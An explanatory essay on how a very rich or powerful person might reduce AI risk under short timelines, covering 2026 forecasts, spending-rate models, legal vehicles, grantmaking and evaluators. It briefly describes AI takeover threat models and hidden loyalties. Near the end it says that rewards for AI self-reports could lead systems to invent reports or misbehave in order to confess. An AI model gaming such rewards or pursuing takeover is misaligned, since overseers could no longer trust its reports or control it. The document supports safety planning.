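# What a very rich or powerful person could do to reduce AI risk if transformative AI were near

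## Who could act, what powers do they have, and how soon is "near"?

In November 2021, Greg Colbourn asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good with money and careers, what they would do if they had great wealth, power or influence and thought AI would soon become dangerous. He specified that this person either had at least $1 billion, headed a $10 billion organisation or had a million followers, and put the chance of an AI catastrophe within two years at 10% or more. Readers suggested ways to fund research and win over the people in charge.

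The question was close to a thought experiment then, but five years later people near the centre of the industry publicly hold such beliefs. Paul Christiano helped invent the training technique that made ChatGPT possible, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. In November 2026 he put the risk of an AI takeover over the following year at roughly 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His estimate is well above Colbourn's threshold, which comes to a little over 5% a year if spread evenly over its two years.

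### Catastrophe and arrival

Colbourn's threshold was for catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a civilisation. Much of the public argument is instead about the arrival of transformative AI, which is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who expect it within a few years have "short timelines". They may still think catastrophe is unlikely, for example because they trust developers to keep their systems under control. Catastrophe could also come before transformative AI, since a group might start an epidemic with help from a system far too weak to transform the economy.

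In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that people who talk about timelines may mean the time until a system has some particular capability, until humans drop out of AI research, until a visible takeover, or until everyone is dead. He also names a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. That point is the real deadline for anyone deciding when to act, and it may well pass while daily life goes on as usual.

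Christiano's estimates show that the chance of superintelligence arriving can be very different from the chance of catastrophe. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he gives about a one in three chance that superintelligence, meaning systems much better than humans at almost everything, arrives within a year if development does not slow. Because that figure assumes nobody slows down, dividing his 10% estimate of takeover risk by it does not show that three superintelligences in ten would take over. If developers race ahead without precautions, he puts the takeover risk at significantly more than 10%.

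AI can cause catastrophe in several ways, and an action that prevents one may not prevent the others. Christiano has loss of control in mind. In a lecture series published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano describes a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with their own goals control Earth as humans do now, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a lone citizen against the US military. Alignment research addresses this risk by trying to make systems pursue what their makers or users intend, and control research addresses it by trying to catch misaligned systems before they do harm.

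Neither does much against a seizure of power by people. Benjamin Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, points out that a company with obedient AI could command the workforce of a whole country, watch every citizen and build a robot army loyal to one person. He proposes different remedies for this, such as tests for hidden loyalties and models that refuse to serve a single person's command. Engineered pandemics are a third route to catastrophe, and the useful measures against them (sequencing the genetic material in wastewater, stockpiling masks, cleaning indoor air) work regardless of who built the model. Theft of a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability yet reached, makes the other routes harder to block, though it is not a catastrophe in itself. It undermines any slowdown too, because the thief can continue where the careful developer stopped. Todd also fears that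 countries could go to war if they believe an AI boom is about to leave them behind for good.

The routes can conflict. For example, a billionaire who buys control of an AI company to keep its systems safe also concentrates more power in one person.

### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

The forecasts that expected transformative AI soonest abruptly moved even earlier in November 2026, and the biggest cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a composite of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since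 October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Human researchers still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, revised its dates within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's estimates that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even under their most aggressive model. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system that a company would rather lose its entire human research staff than do without. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar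 work before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the forecasters warn that they published in haste and may have made modelling errors.

The report supports only limited conclusions, because it covers a single company and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR also concedes that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Outsiders therefore have to take the key step largely on trust. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger seriously, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

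Some forecasters expect AGI (artificial general intelligence) later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It set a demanding definition of AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting world events, gave 2047. The crowd forecast on the site Metaculus falls between these dates and those of the AI Futures Project. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, it gave AGI a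 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, as of February 2026. Metaculus's definition includes general robotics, which may make the forecast later, and leaves out long-running independent work, which may make it earlier.

The panel answered before METR's report appeared and might answer differently today, but some well-informed people who had the report were still not persuaded. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI systems can improve themselves through many rounds on a fixed stock of computing power. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), published on 27 November, he puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10–20%, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040. In the same conversation, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such self-improvement at more than 50%.

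The most concrete argument against the fast forecasts uses records of daily work inside the companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the length of tasks that benchmarks imply models can complete with the length of tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google actually give them. Models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, a figure Naam adjusted upward. Estimates from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times longer. Naam grants that exponential growth would soon close such a gap, since a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings, so his case depends on the rate of growth. From June to October, OpenAI's in-house figure rose much more slowly than the fast forecasts require. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's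 acceleration.

Naam and METR may both be right about what they measured, because researchers with assistants that often fail can still do far more work if they catch the failures. Neither set of figures shows whether the humans will soon become unnecessary, and the fast forecasts depend on that.

Forecasters who expected faster progress have been more accurate so far, though the record is short. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the last 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. The expert panel was asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026.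 Its members gave medians between three and four hours, and METR posted a result of three hours and six minutes before the survey had closed.

Estimates of the risk of catastrophe vary even more. The experts' estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) is 0.3% for an AI-linked catastrophe by 2030, rising to 2% by mid-century. Someone at Colbourn's threshold sees a risk more than thirty times as large, over a shorter period. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that no validated method produces these numbers, and that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that a forecaster's guess cannot supply. Christiano agrees that there is no quantitative model or reference class for a takeover and that any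 figure is somebody's opinion, but he thinks the danger is high enough to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor direct their argument at policymakers. A private donor who pays for better masks needs less justification than a state that bans a line of research, and a donor who pays to get it banned falls in between.

Because the timing is uncertain, Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027.

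### Wealth, office, audience and access

Colbourn's three thresholds stand for different kinds of power, which fail in different places.

A very rich person can fund work that has no commercial buyer or government funder. They can spend their money without anyone's approval and move it from one problem to another as the evidence changes. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have paid for a large part of the research on AI safety, mainly through the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Such a donor can set up a new laboratory but cannot order someone else's laboratory to stop a training run.

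Some actions require a position of authority. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, decides what his company trains, releases and reveals, subject to his board. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes how Anthropic, under him, gave METR benchmark scores of unreleased models and interviews with its researchers, access that no outside donor could have bought. But he has no authority over other companies, so when he called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down, he could only ask. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Donald Trump disagreed with it. Public office works in much the same way on a larger scale. A head of government can propose laws and open talks with other states, which no company can do.

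A person with an audience can change what other people want, including officials and voters. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prize winner and one of the best-known scientists in the field, co-founded the AI Safety Foundation and hosts its annual Hinton Lectures, where Christiano told the public that there was a high risk of takeover within three years. Hinton can make a subject respectable, which advertising seldom does, but he has no authority to make anyone act on it.

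Access means influence over the few people who can make a decision, and Colbourn's count of followers does not measure it. Christiano does not need a million followers to be heard by OpenAI or the US government's AI agency, because he sits on the OpenAI committee that governs safety and security across the company and advises the agency, whose safety work he used to lead. According to Constantin, he thinks labs should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, and that a pause is reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it. He said this as a private citizen and did not say where anyone else stood. Insiders usually accept such limits in exchange for access, since they can seldom repeat publicly what they learn in private.

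A few people hold several of these powers at once. Elon Musk has a fortune, controls an AI developer and owns much of the platform where he addresses his followers.

### How a rich person acts in the United States

Officeholders act through the organisation they head, but a rich person has to choose a legal vehicle. Each vehicle involves a different trade-off between tax relief, political freedom and privacy.

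- A 501(c)(3) organisation, which takes its name from a section of the tax code, is a charity that may fund research and education and lobby a little (a private foundation, the kind that one family endows, hardly at all) but may not take part in election campaigns; it publishes most of its grants each year, and only a private foundation must also publish its donors' names.
- A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby without limit for its cause and may campaign so long as campaigning is not its main activity; its donors get no charitable deduction, and the public seldom learns who they are unless they gave specifically for election spending.
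- A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not give them money or coordinate its spending with them, and it must report its spending and every donor of more than $200 a year to the Federal Election Commission, which publishes the reports.
- A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity: the donor takes the tax deduction at once, recommends grants to other charities later and on no fixed timetable, and stays out of sight, because the charity publishes the grants without saying who recommended them.
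- A limited liability company, when a donor uses one in place of a foundation, may make gifts, buy shares, lobby and pay for political advertising from a single purse; money earns no deduction merely by going in, and the company need not publish its grants, though its lobbying and election spending can appear in public registers.
- Plain investment buys a claim on profits and usually some votes; an investor in a private company rarely has to tell the public anything, whereas anyone who acquires more than 5% of the voting shares of a listed company must file a disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

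Donors often use several of these vehicles at once, which can hide information that each would reveal if used alone. If a 501(c)(4) organisation gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report names the organisation but may not name the person who supplied the money.

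## How fast should the money be spent if time is short?

A donor who expects transformative AI within a few years has less reason to spend only what their investments earn, as a foundation meant to last forever does, because money left over after the point of no return cannot reduce the risk. Spending everything at once is also wasteful, because a sensible donor funds the best projects first and each further million goes to something weaker. The right pace depends on how likely the point of no return is to come soon and how quickly project quality falls as spending rises.

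### A two-year example

Suppose a donor has a fund of size 1 and two years in which to spend it. They spend a share x now and invest the rest at a return of r, which leaves (1−x)(1+r) for next year. There is a chance h, the hazard rate, that the deadline passes first and the remaining money comes too late. Suppose also that the good done in a year equals the square root of the spending, so that four times the money does twice the good. The donor wants to maximise

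√x + (1−h)√((1−x)(1+r)).

At the best split, moving a little money from one year to the other makes no difference. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1−x)/x = (1−h)²(1+r), and therefore

x = 1 / (1 + (1−h)²(1+r)).

With a return of 7% and no deadline, the donor should spend 48% now. Colbourn's threshold, a hazard of about 5% a year, raises this to 51%, so a modest hazard barely changes the split. A hazard of 10% raises it to 54%, and a hazard of 50% raises it to 79%. At a hazard of 10%, a donor who spends everything now does 27% less good than with the best split. At 50%, spending everything now does only 11% less good than the best split, while saving everything does 54% less.

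The two-year limit leaves out part of the effect. If the donor could keep spending until the deadline arrived, and the annual hazard h and return r stayed constant, they should spend a fixed fraction of the remaining fund each year, equal to 1 − (1−h)²(1+r). That is about 3% a year at a hazard of 5%, 13% at 10%, and 73% at 50%. Below a hazard of about 3.3%, the investments grow fast enough that the donor always does better by waiting.

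The relevant hazard is the chance of passing the point of no return. Someone who puts catastrophe at 5% a year but expects AI companies to become impossible to influence next year should therefore use a hazard rate much higher than 5%.

The example holds the hazard fixed, though a donor may be spending to postpone the deadline. It assumes that a grant does all its good in the year the donor pays it. It also assumes that this year's grants do not affect what next year's money can buy, but early grants often train the people who will use later ones. It ignores other donors and anything the donor might learn by waiting. The square root is a guess, and if returns diminish more steeply, the donor should spread the money more evenly.

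### A model of the whole field's spending

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, fill some of these gaps. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk, which they put at $4 billion, and who divides it each year between research, influence and savings. Research includes technical knowledge and skilled people. Influence means control over how companies develop AGI, whether through personal connections or through laws. Three equations describe how the stocks of money (M), research (R) and influence (I) change over time:

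dM/dt = rM − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^η_R · R^α_R + λ_R · R

dI/dt = x_I^η_I · I^α_I · c − λ_I · I

Here x_R and x_I are yearly spending on research and influence. The exponents η set how steeply returns diminish, and the exponents α set whether a stock becomes cheaper to add to as it grows. The λ terms let each stock grow or decay on its own, and c falls as more people compete to influence AI developers.

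Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder chooses the spending plan that gives the highest average chance of success over all the dates when AGI might arrive, with a 2% yearly discount for other disasters that could make the work pointless.

Cook and Corlouer had to guess most of the inputs. They assume that doubling research spending adds 23% to the yearly growth in research, and that doubling spending on influence adds 15%. They also assume that research loses about 3% of its value a year, while influence loses half its value in under three years because the companies a funder can influence may fall behind.

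The table shows what share of its money the funder should spend each year up to 2030, depending on the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving and how hard it is to make AGI go well. The figures in brackets show how much better this plan scores than spending a steady 4% a year.

| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (38%) | 30% (39%) | 35% (12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (18%) | 12% (15%) | 8% (6%) |
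| 2050 | 15% (12%) | 10% (12%) | 5% (2%) |

At the time, Cook and Corlouer estimated that the field was spending at most 3% a year. Even their earliest median date for AGI was eight years away, so a donor who now expects AGI in 2027 or 2028 would probably have to spend faster than any rate in the table. But if no affordable effort can reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve in the time left, the donor may do better to save in case AI comes late. Cook and Corlouer find that this is only occasionally the best plan.

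The model drew several objections on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader argued that a donor who controls only part of the money has to consider how other donors will react, since they may spend less if the donor spends more. Cook replied that the people funding this work share a goal and so behave enough like one funder for the model to apply. Another reader suspected that spending at these rates would do harm by giving the field a reputation for extravagance. The same reader wondered whether donors had already funded every project worth funding. The model assumes that there is always a slightly worse project left to fund. This last objection matters most to a very rich donor, who is the most likely to run out of good projects.

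Cook and Corlouer based their $4 billion on an estimate of the effective altruism community's total wealth. More than half of that total belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, within three weeks of publication. A donor whose fortune is in one volatile company should add the chance of losing it to the hazard rate, because lost money is as useless as money left over after the deadline.

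*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a rival model with much lower spending rates. Even if the median date for AGI is only ten years away, its funder spends just 5% a year in the first decade, mainly because the funder also values money left over after AGI arrives safely. In an earlier draft, which gave leftover money no value, the funder spent far more, in some cases everything at once. The two models therefore differ largely in what the money is for. Someone who wants to leave a fortune to other causes should spend more slowly than someone who cares only about getting through the transition. The rival model also sets spending only once a decade, so it is a poor guide to a deadline two years away.

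### Which arrival dates to prepare for

A donor has to choose which futures to prepare for as well as how fast to spend. Cotton-Barratt argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that people should give extra weight to AI arriving early, even though almost everyone then thought it would come late. He reasoned that people can see more clearly what will help if AI comes soon, because the systems and companies involved will resemble today's. He also argued that if AI comes late, many more people will have worked on the problem by then, so one more person's effort today adds less.

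He made the second reason precise by assuming that nobody knows how hard the problem is. The chance of solving it then rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work, so an extra unit of work is worth about one divided by that total. The value of work on early arrival relative to late arrival is the product of three ratios: how likely early arrival is compared with late, how much better people can target their work on early arrival, and how much more work the late problem will eventually receive. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. By these estimates, work on early arrival is about three times as valuable, even though late arrival is more than four times as likely.

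One reason to prefer the late problem is that, with decades to spare, a donor can pay to recruit people who will recruit others, and the effort compounds. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, where today's work on each problem keeps attracting more, work on the late problem was about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models, and the estimates varied so much that replacing one colleague's numbers with another's could reverse the answer.

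For a donor who thinks early and late arrival equally likely, the first ratio rises from 0.22 to 1, and both models favour early arrival, by factors of 15 and 3. But Cotton-Barratt compared the next twenty years with the fifty after that, whereas a donor today is more likely to be comparing 2027 with 2032. Both of his reasons are much weaker over that shorter gap, because people can see what would help in 2032 almost as clearly as in 2027, and five more years of work will not multiply the total by ten.

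Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the chance of each arrival date from its leverage, meaning how much good a donor could do if that date were the true one. It argues that people who favour early dates have overlooked some advantages of later ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a possible advantage of this kind. Alignment research becomes more relevant as the date approaches, because researchers can be more confident they are experimenting on the right kind of system. If AI arrives in 2027, today's models are already close to the right kind. If it arrives in 2040, a dollar saved until 2037 may buy much more useful experiments than a dollar spent now.

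A donor who is unsure when transformative AI will arrive can fund work for several possible dates. Cotton-Barratt suggests separate projects for each, since a single plan for every date may not suit any of them well. If returns are logarithmic, as in his model, the field's total spending should be split according to the odds, so someone who puts a 70% chance on early arrival should want 70% of the money to go to work that produces results early. An individual donor should therefore look at what others already fund and fill the larger gap, which may be in work for the arrival date they think less likely.

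### What can still finish in time

Some projects take much longer than others to produce anything. The table sorts examples by rough lead time and shows the chance that each finishes before the deadline, for three hazard rates.

| Lead time | Examples | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month | Extra computing for an existing research team; masks already in a warehouse; an advertising campaign | over 99% | 99% | 94% |
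| A year | A new research organisation; a training fellowship; a campaign for a bill | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| Five years | Doctoral training; a new university department; an international inspectorate | 77% | 59% | 3% |

At a hazard of 10% a year, a five-year project must do about one and a half times as much good as a one-year project to be worth funding first. At 50%, it must do 16 times as much. A donor who expects the deadline within two years should therefore put most of the money into existing organisations that can use more. Long projects are still useful as a hedge in case transformative AI arrives later than expected, but the donor should start them now, because every year of delay pushes their results back by a year.

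Before any work begins, a donor has to find a project, check it and sign an agreement, and there are too few experienced grantmakers to do this quickly for large sums. A grant paid out over three years may also look like fast spending even if most of the work will happen in the third year. A donor in a hurry could instead ask what the recipient can finish in the next six months, and pay for that first.

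Some people would rather hold money back for the final months, when the danger will be plain and they will know what to buy. Cook and Corlouer call the moment when this becomes possible a fire alarm. In their model, being able to spend 10% of the money in the last six months improved the result by 36%. But a reader found that the value of last-minute spending changed depending on whether they counted money in dollars or in millions of dollars, so that figure is unreliable. (Their main results do not depend on it, because they assume no alarm.)

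Cook and Corlouer also expected last-minute money to buy little research, since the most useful technical work might by then take place inside a few closely guarded companies. They guessed that doubling this money would add only about 4% to the research done. Informed people may also disagree about whether the alarm has sounded, as they did over METR's findings about Anthropic, so a donor who waits for everyone to agree will probably wait too long. Still, a reserve costs little if the donor keeps it in cash or other assets that sell within days, and has already settled who may approve a grant and which groups would receive one.

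### Buying AI shares as a hedge

The donor can invest unspent money in assets that do best in the futures where money is most needed. Shares in chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers should rise most if AI advances quickly, so a fund that holds them would grow when the danger is close and shrink when it is distant. Philanthropists call this approach mission hedging.

Moving savings into AI shares makes sense only if money does more good in the fast world than in the slow one. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely, and that AI shares gain 57% in the fast world and lose 43% in the slow one, for an average gain of 7%, the same as an ordinary fund. If the good done grows with the square root of the amount spent, moving all the savings into AI shares beats keeping them in the ordinary fund only if a grant of a given size does at least 28% more good in the fast world. Moving a small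 part of the savings is worthwhile if grants do even slightly more good there.

The hedge can fail even if transformative AI comes soon. Share prices might jump only once AI has begun to replace whole research staffs, when it may be too late for grants to matter. Investors may also have priced in rapid progress already, in which case the shares could fall even if progress is as fast as they expected. The profits might go to companies whose shares the donor does not own, or to governments that tax them or take over the developers.

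A large gain on paper may be hard to spend, because owners of private company shares often cannot sell when they like. A comment under *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd that about half of the effective altruism community's capital was too illiquid to spend.

Holding AI shares also creates a conflict of interest for a donor who campaigns for a slowdown. They would lose money if the campaign succeeded, which could weaken their resolve and would make other people doubt their motives. Donors whose wealth comes from AI already have this conflict, and they may need to sell some shares to be sure of having money to give if prices fall.

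### How much a whole society should spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what the United States as a whole should spend. Jones, a Stanford economist, starts from the $10 million value that US agencies place on one life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the country gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of people.

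In Jones's model, the danger comes once, after a fixed number of years, and until then spending can reduce it. The baseline is a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, he calculates that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year. The figure rises to 16.9% if the danger is five years away and falls to 10.2% if it is twenty years away, because a longer wait spreads the effort over more years.

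Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the time available. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the runs the best amount was zero, typically because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In 65% of runs it was at least 1%, which for the US is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones declined to name an exact figure but said the right amount was far above current spending.

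The larger percentages are hard to reconcile with Jones's inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. In the baseline, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is valued at $10 million, the reduction is worth about $33,000 to each person, a quarter of the cost. The discrepancy probably arises because the equations include only one year of lost consumption, although the spending continues for ten.

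A smaller programme is easier to justify. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $8,500, which is worth paying if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.085 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of the risk if the risk is 1%, and less than a hundredth if it is 10%. Nobody has shown that spending on this scale would achieve even that, but the required reduction is small enough to make the case plausible.

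A donor who gave away $1 billion in a year would supply about 0.3% of such a programme. In practice, then, what one person should spend is limited by how many projects can use the money to reduce the risk, not by the value of reducing it.

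## What can money buy in safety research, and what limits it?

AI safety research is a small field, so one very rich donor could outspend everyone who now gives to it. A few thousand people worldwide work on AI risk. The largest philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, granted more than $140 million for technical safety research in 2025, up from $40 million the year before. A donor who gave $1 billion a year would spend about seven times what Coefficient Giving did in 2025.

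Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In early 2025, Benjamin Todd estimated that this one source supplied over half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety, and that many organisations relied on it for about 80% of their budgets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly gives away the fortune of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, distributes tens of millions of dollars a year. AI companies also pay for a good deal of safety research.

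When one funder is this dominant, projects it declines to support tend to go unfunded. By early 2025 Good Ventures had stopped funding research on digital sentience, many think tanks outside the United States, and many Republican-leaning think tanks inside it. Coefficient Giving estimates that the projects it recommends to other donors typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. The estimate favors Coefficient Giving's own recommendations, but the reasoning is sound. A new donor should probably start with these gaps, though one with $1 billion would soon fill them.

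### Grants, new institutes and salaries

The fastest way to spend is to give more to groups that already do good work. They have managers, staff and a list of projects they could not afford, so the money can reach research within weeks. But a group can only grow so fast. One respondent to an online question about how to spend $1 billion on AI safety pointed out that a group given more than it needs just has to find other recipients for the money.

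A donor can also top up a fund that has more good proposals than money. In February 2026, OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute (Business Today, 2026). OpenAI explained that the fund already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. For a donor with two years, this saves most of the time needed to advertise a programme and judge applications.

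A sudden increase in funding can do harm if the money soon stops. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund greatly increased the money available, and people left their jobs to start safety organisations. FTX collapsed within months, leaving many more people to compete for roughly the old amount. A donor who expects transformative AI in two years can avoid this by paying two years' costs in advance.

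Founding an institute gives the donor more say over the research, but it needs a leader who can both judge research and run an organisation, and most such people already have a job they care about. The person who answered the $1 billion question doubted that a new alignment organisation could grow well beyond 50 people. They thought that even over ten years, only about 60% of the money could go to clearly good projects, and the rest would have to pay for training ordinary mathematicians, philosophers and programmers as safety researchers. That training would produce little before a two-year deadline, and a new institute might spend half that time recruiting. It makes more sense to help an existing team leave its parent organisation and expand.

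Higher salaries could bring in people who already have the skills. One answer to Colbourn's question in 2021 was to hire everyone who had done solid work on safety. Many of those people now work on safety full time, so hiring them would mostly move them between employers. A larger group works on making models more capable at AI companies, where most senior researchers earn between $500,000 and $1 million a year. Hiring 200 of them at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year and noticeably enlarge the field.

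Paying much more than this might achieve little. One estimate of the upper limit is $7 billion, enough for 50 stars at $100 million a year each, which is what Meta offered researchers at rival companies, and 200 junior researchers at $10 million each. Its author considers this extremely optimistic, because the best researchers are already rich and often loyal to their company, and Meta seems to have won few of them. Some would also be poor at safety research, which requires different skills and interests. Even good recruits need months to leave their jobs and learn the field, so a donor should expect most of their results in the second year.

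### Computing power and prizes

Computing power is quick to buy, but researchers disagree about how much more they could use. Those at AI companies say they benefit greatly from having plenty of it, while those outside seldom name a shortage as their main problem, perhaps because they have never planned experiments that would need so much. The person who made the salary estimate guesses that outside safety research could use about $100 million worth of computing a year. Using a large cluster also takes engineers, whom small groups often lack, so a donor should offer engineers along with the machines.

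Prizes let a donor pay only for success, without knowing in advance who will succeed. But the donor has to define success well enough that a useless entry cannot win, which is hard in alignment because researchers do not agree on what a solution would look like. Writing the rules, guiding the entrants and judging the results could take a large share of the two years, so a $1 billion prize for solving alignment would be a poor use of the time.

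Short-term prizes, another of the answers from 2021, suit smaller problems with a clear test, such as finding a hidden flaw that someone has deliberately trained into a model. They mostly attract people who already have an income. An entrant with a 5% chance of winning $1 million would win $50,000 on average but would probably get nothing, which is a bad bet for anyone who would have to give up a salary. Small grants to promising entrants would let more people compete, but the donor would then have to choose whom to fund in advance, which a prize alone avoids.

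Some researchers have tried offering rewards to AI systems that report misbehaviour by themselves or by other systems. A donor could in principle spend a great deal on such rewards. But the rewards could also give systems an incentive to invent reports, or to misbehave so that they can confess, so the donor would also need people to investigate each claim.

### Independent evaluators

Evaluators test models and examine companies' safety claims from outside. Wojciech Zaremba co-founded OpenAI and now runs the OpenAI Foundation's programme on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he argues that the field needs independent institutions to evaluate models and safety claims, even though companies invest heavily in model safety.

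Evaluation suits a short deadline better than most research because results about a current model are immediately useful, as the quick response to METR's report on Anthropic showed. Money can pay for more staff and tests, and it can free evaluators from relying on AI companies for income. A donor can fund a team that is ready to start, but someone inside the company or the government has to give it access.

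An evaluator's independence also depends on who funds it. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a scorecard by critics of the company, finds that nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business it controls. An evaluator that depended on the foundation's money might hesitate to publish bad news about OpenAI. A donor who holds no AI shares could be especially useful for funding evaluators.

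### Too few people to give the money away

In November 2025 Coefficient Giving had three investigators on its technical safety team, so each handled about $47 million of grants that year. Julian Hazell, who works there, guesses that only 30 to 60 people in the world do serious work on AI safety grants. At that rate, a donor would need about 21 investigators to give away $1 billion a year, which is between a third and two thirds of the people in Hazell's estimate.

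Coefficient Giving's growth suggests that the shortage is real. Hazell reports that its team tripled in a year, its grants roughly tripled too, and the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If the team had already been funding every worthwhile project, the extra grants should have done less good per dollar. Tyler John, who used to work there, says that proposals that looked good enough were rejected or waited too long because nobody had time to assess them. Both men are grantmakers, and most of the grants' results are still to come, so they could be wrong about the quality. But the organisation also admitted in its review of 2024 that it had been spending too slowly on technical safety, partly because it struggled to hire senior people.

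A donor can get around the shortage by letting people who know the field decide who gets the money. On the website Manifund, donors give individuals budgets to make small grants on their own judgement. A hundred researchers with $1 million each could distribute $100 million without a new institution. They know which colleagues do good work, but they may also favour their friends, so the donor should publish every grant and require the researchers to declare personal ties.

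The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more formal method. Several advisers each estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at every organisation that applied. Software then simulates the advisers taking turns, each giving a small amount wherever they estimated the next dollar would do the most good, and the funders use the results to decide on grants. An organisation can do well if one adviser rates it very highly, even if the others have doubts that might lead a committee to reject it. This makes unusual ideas more likely to be funded, but it also makes it more likely that one adviser's mistake will lead to a bad grant.

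### The OpenAI Foundation as a test of very large sums

The OpenAI Foundation clearly shows how hard it can be to spend a huge fortune. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor (2025), valued the foundation's stake in the company at about $130 billion. In its tax filing, the foundation reported $167 billion at the end of 2025, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares. This makes it the largest charity in the United States by assets, but it had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

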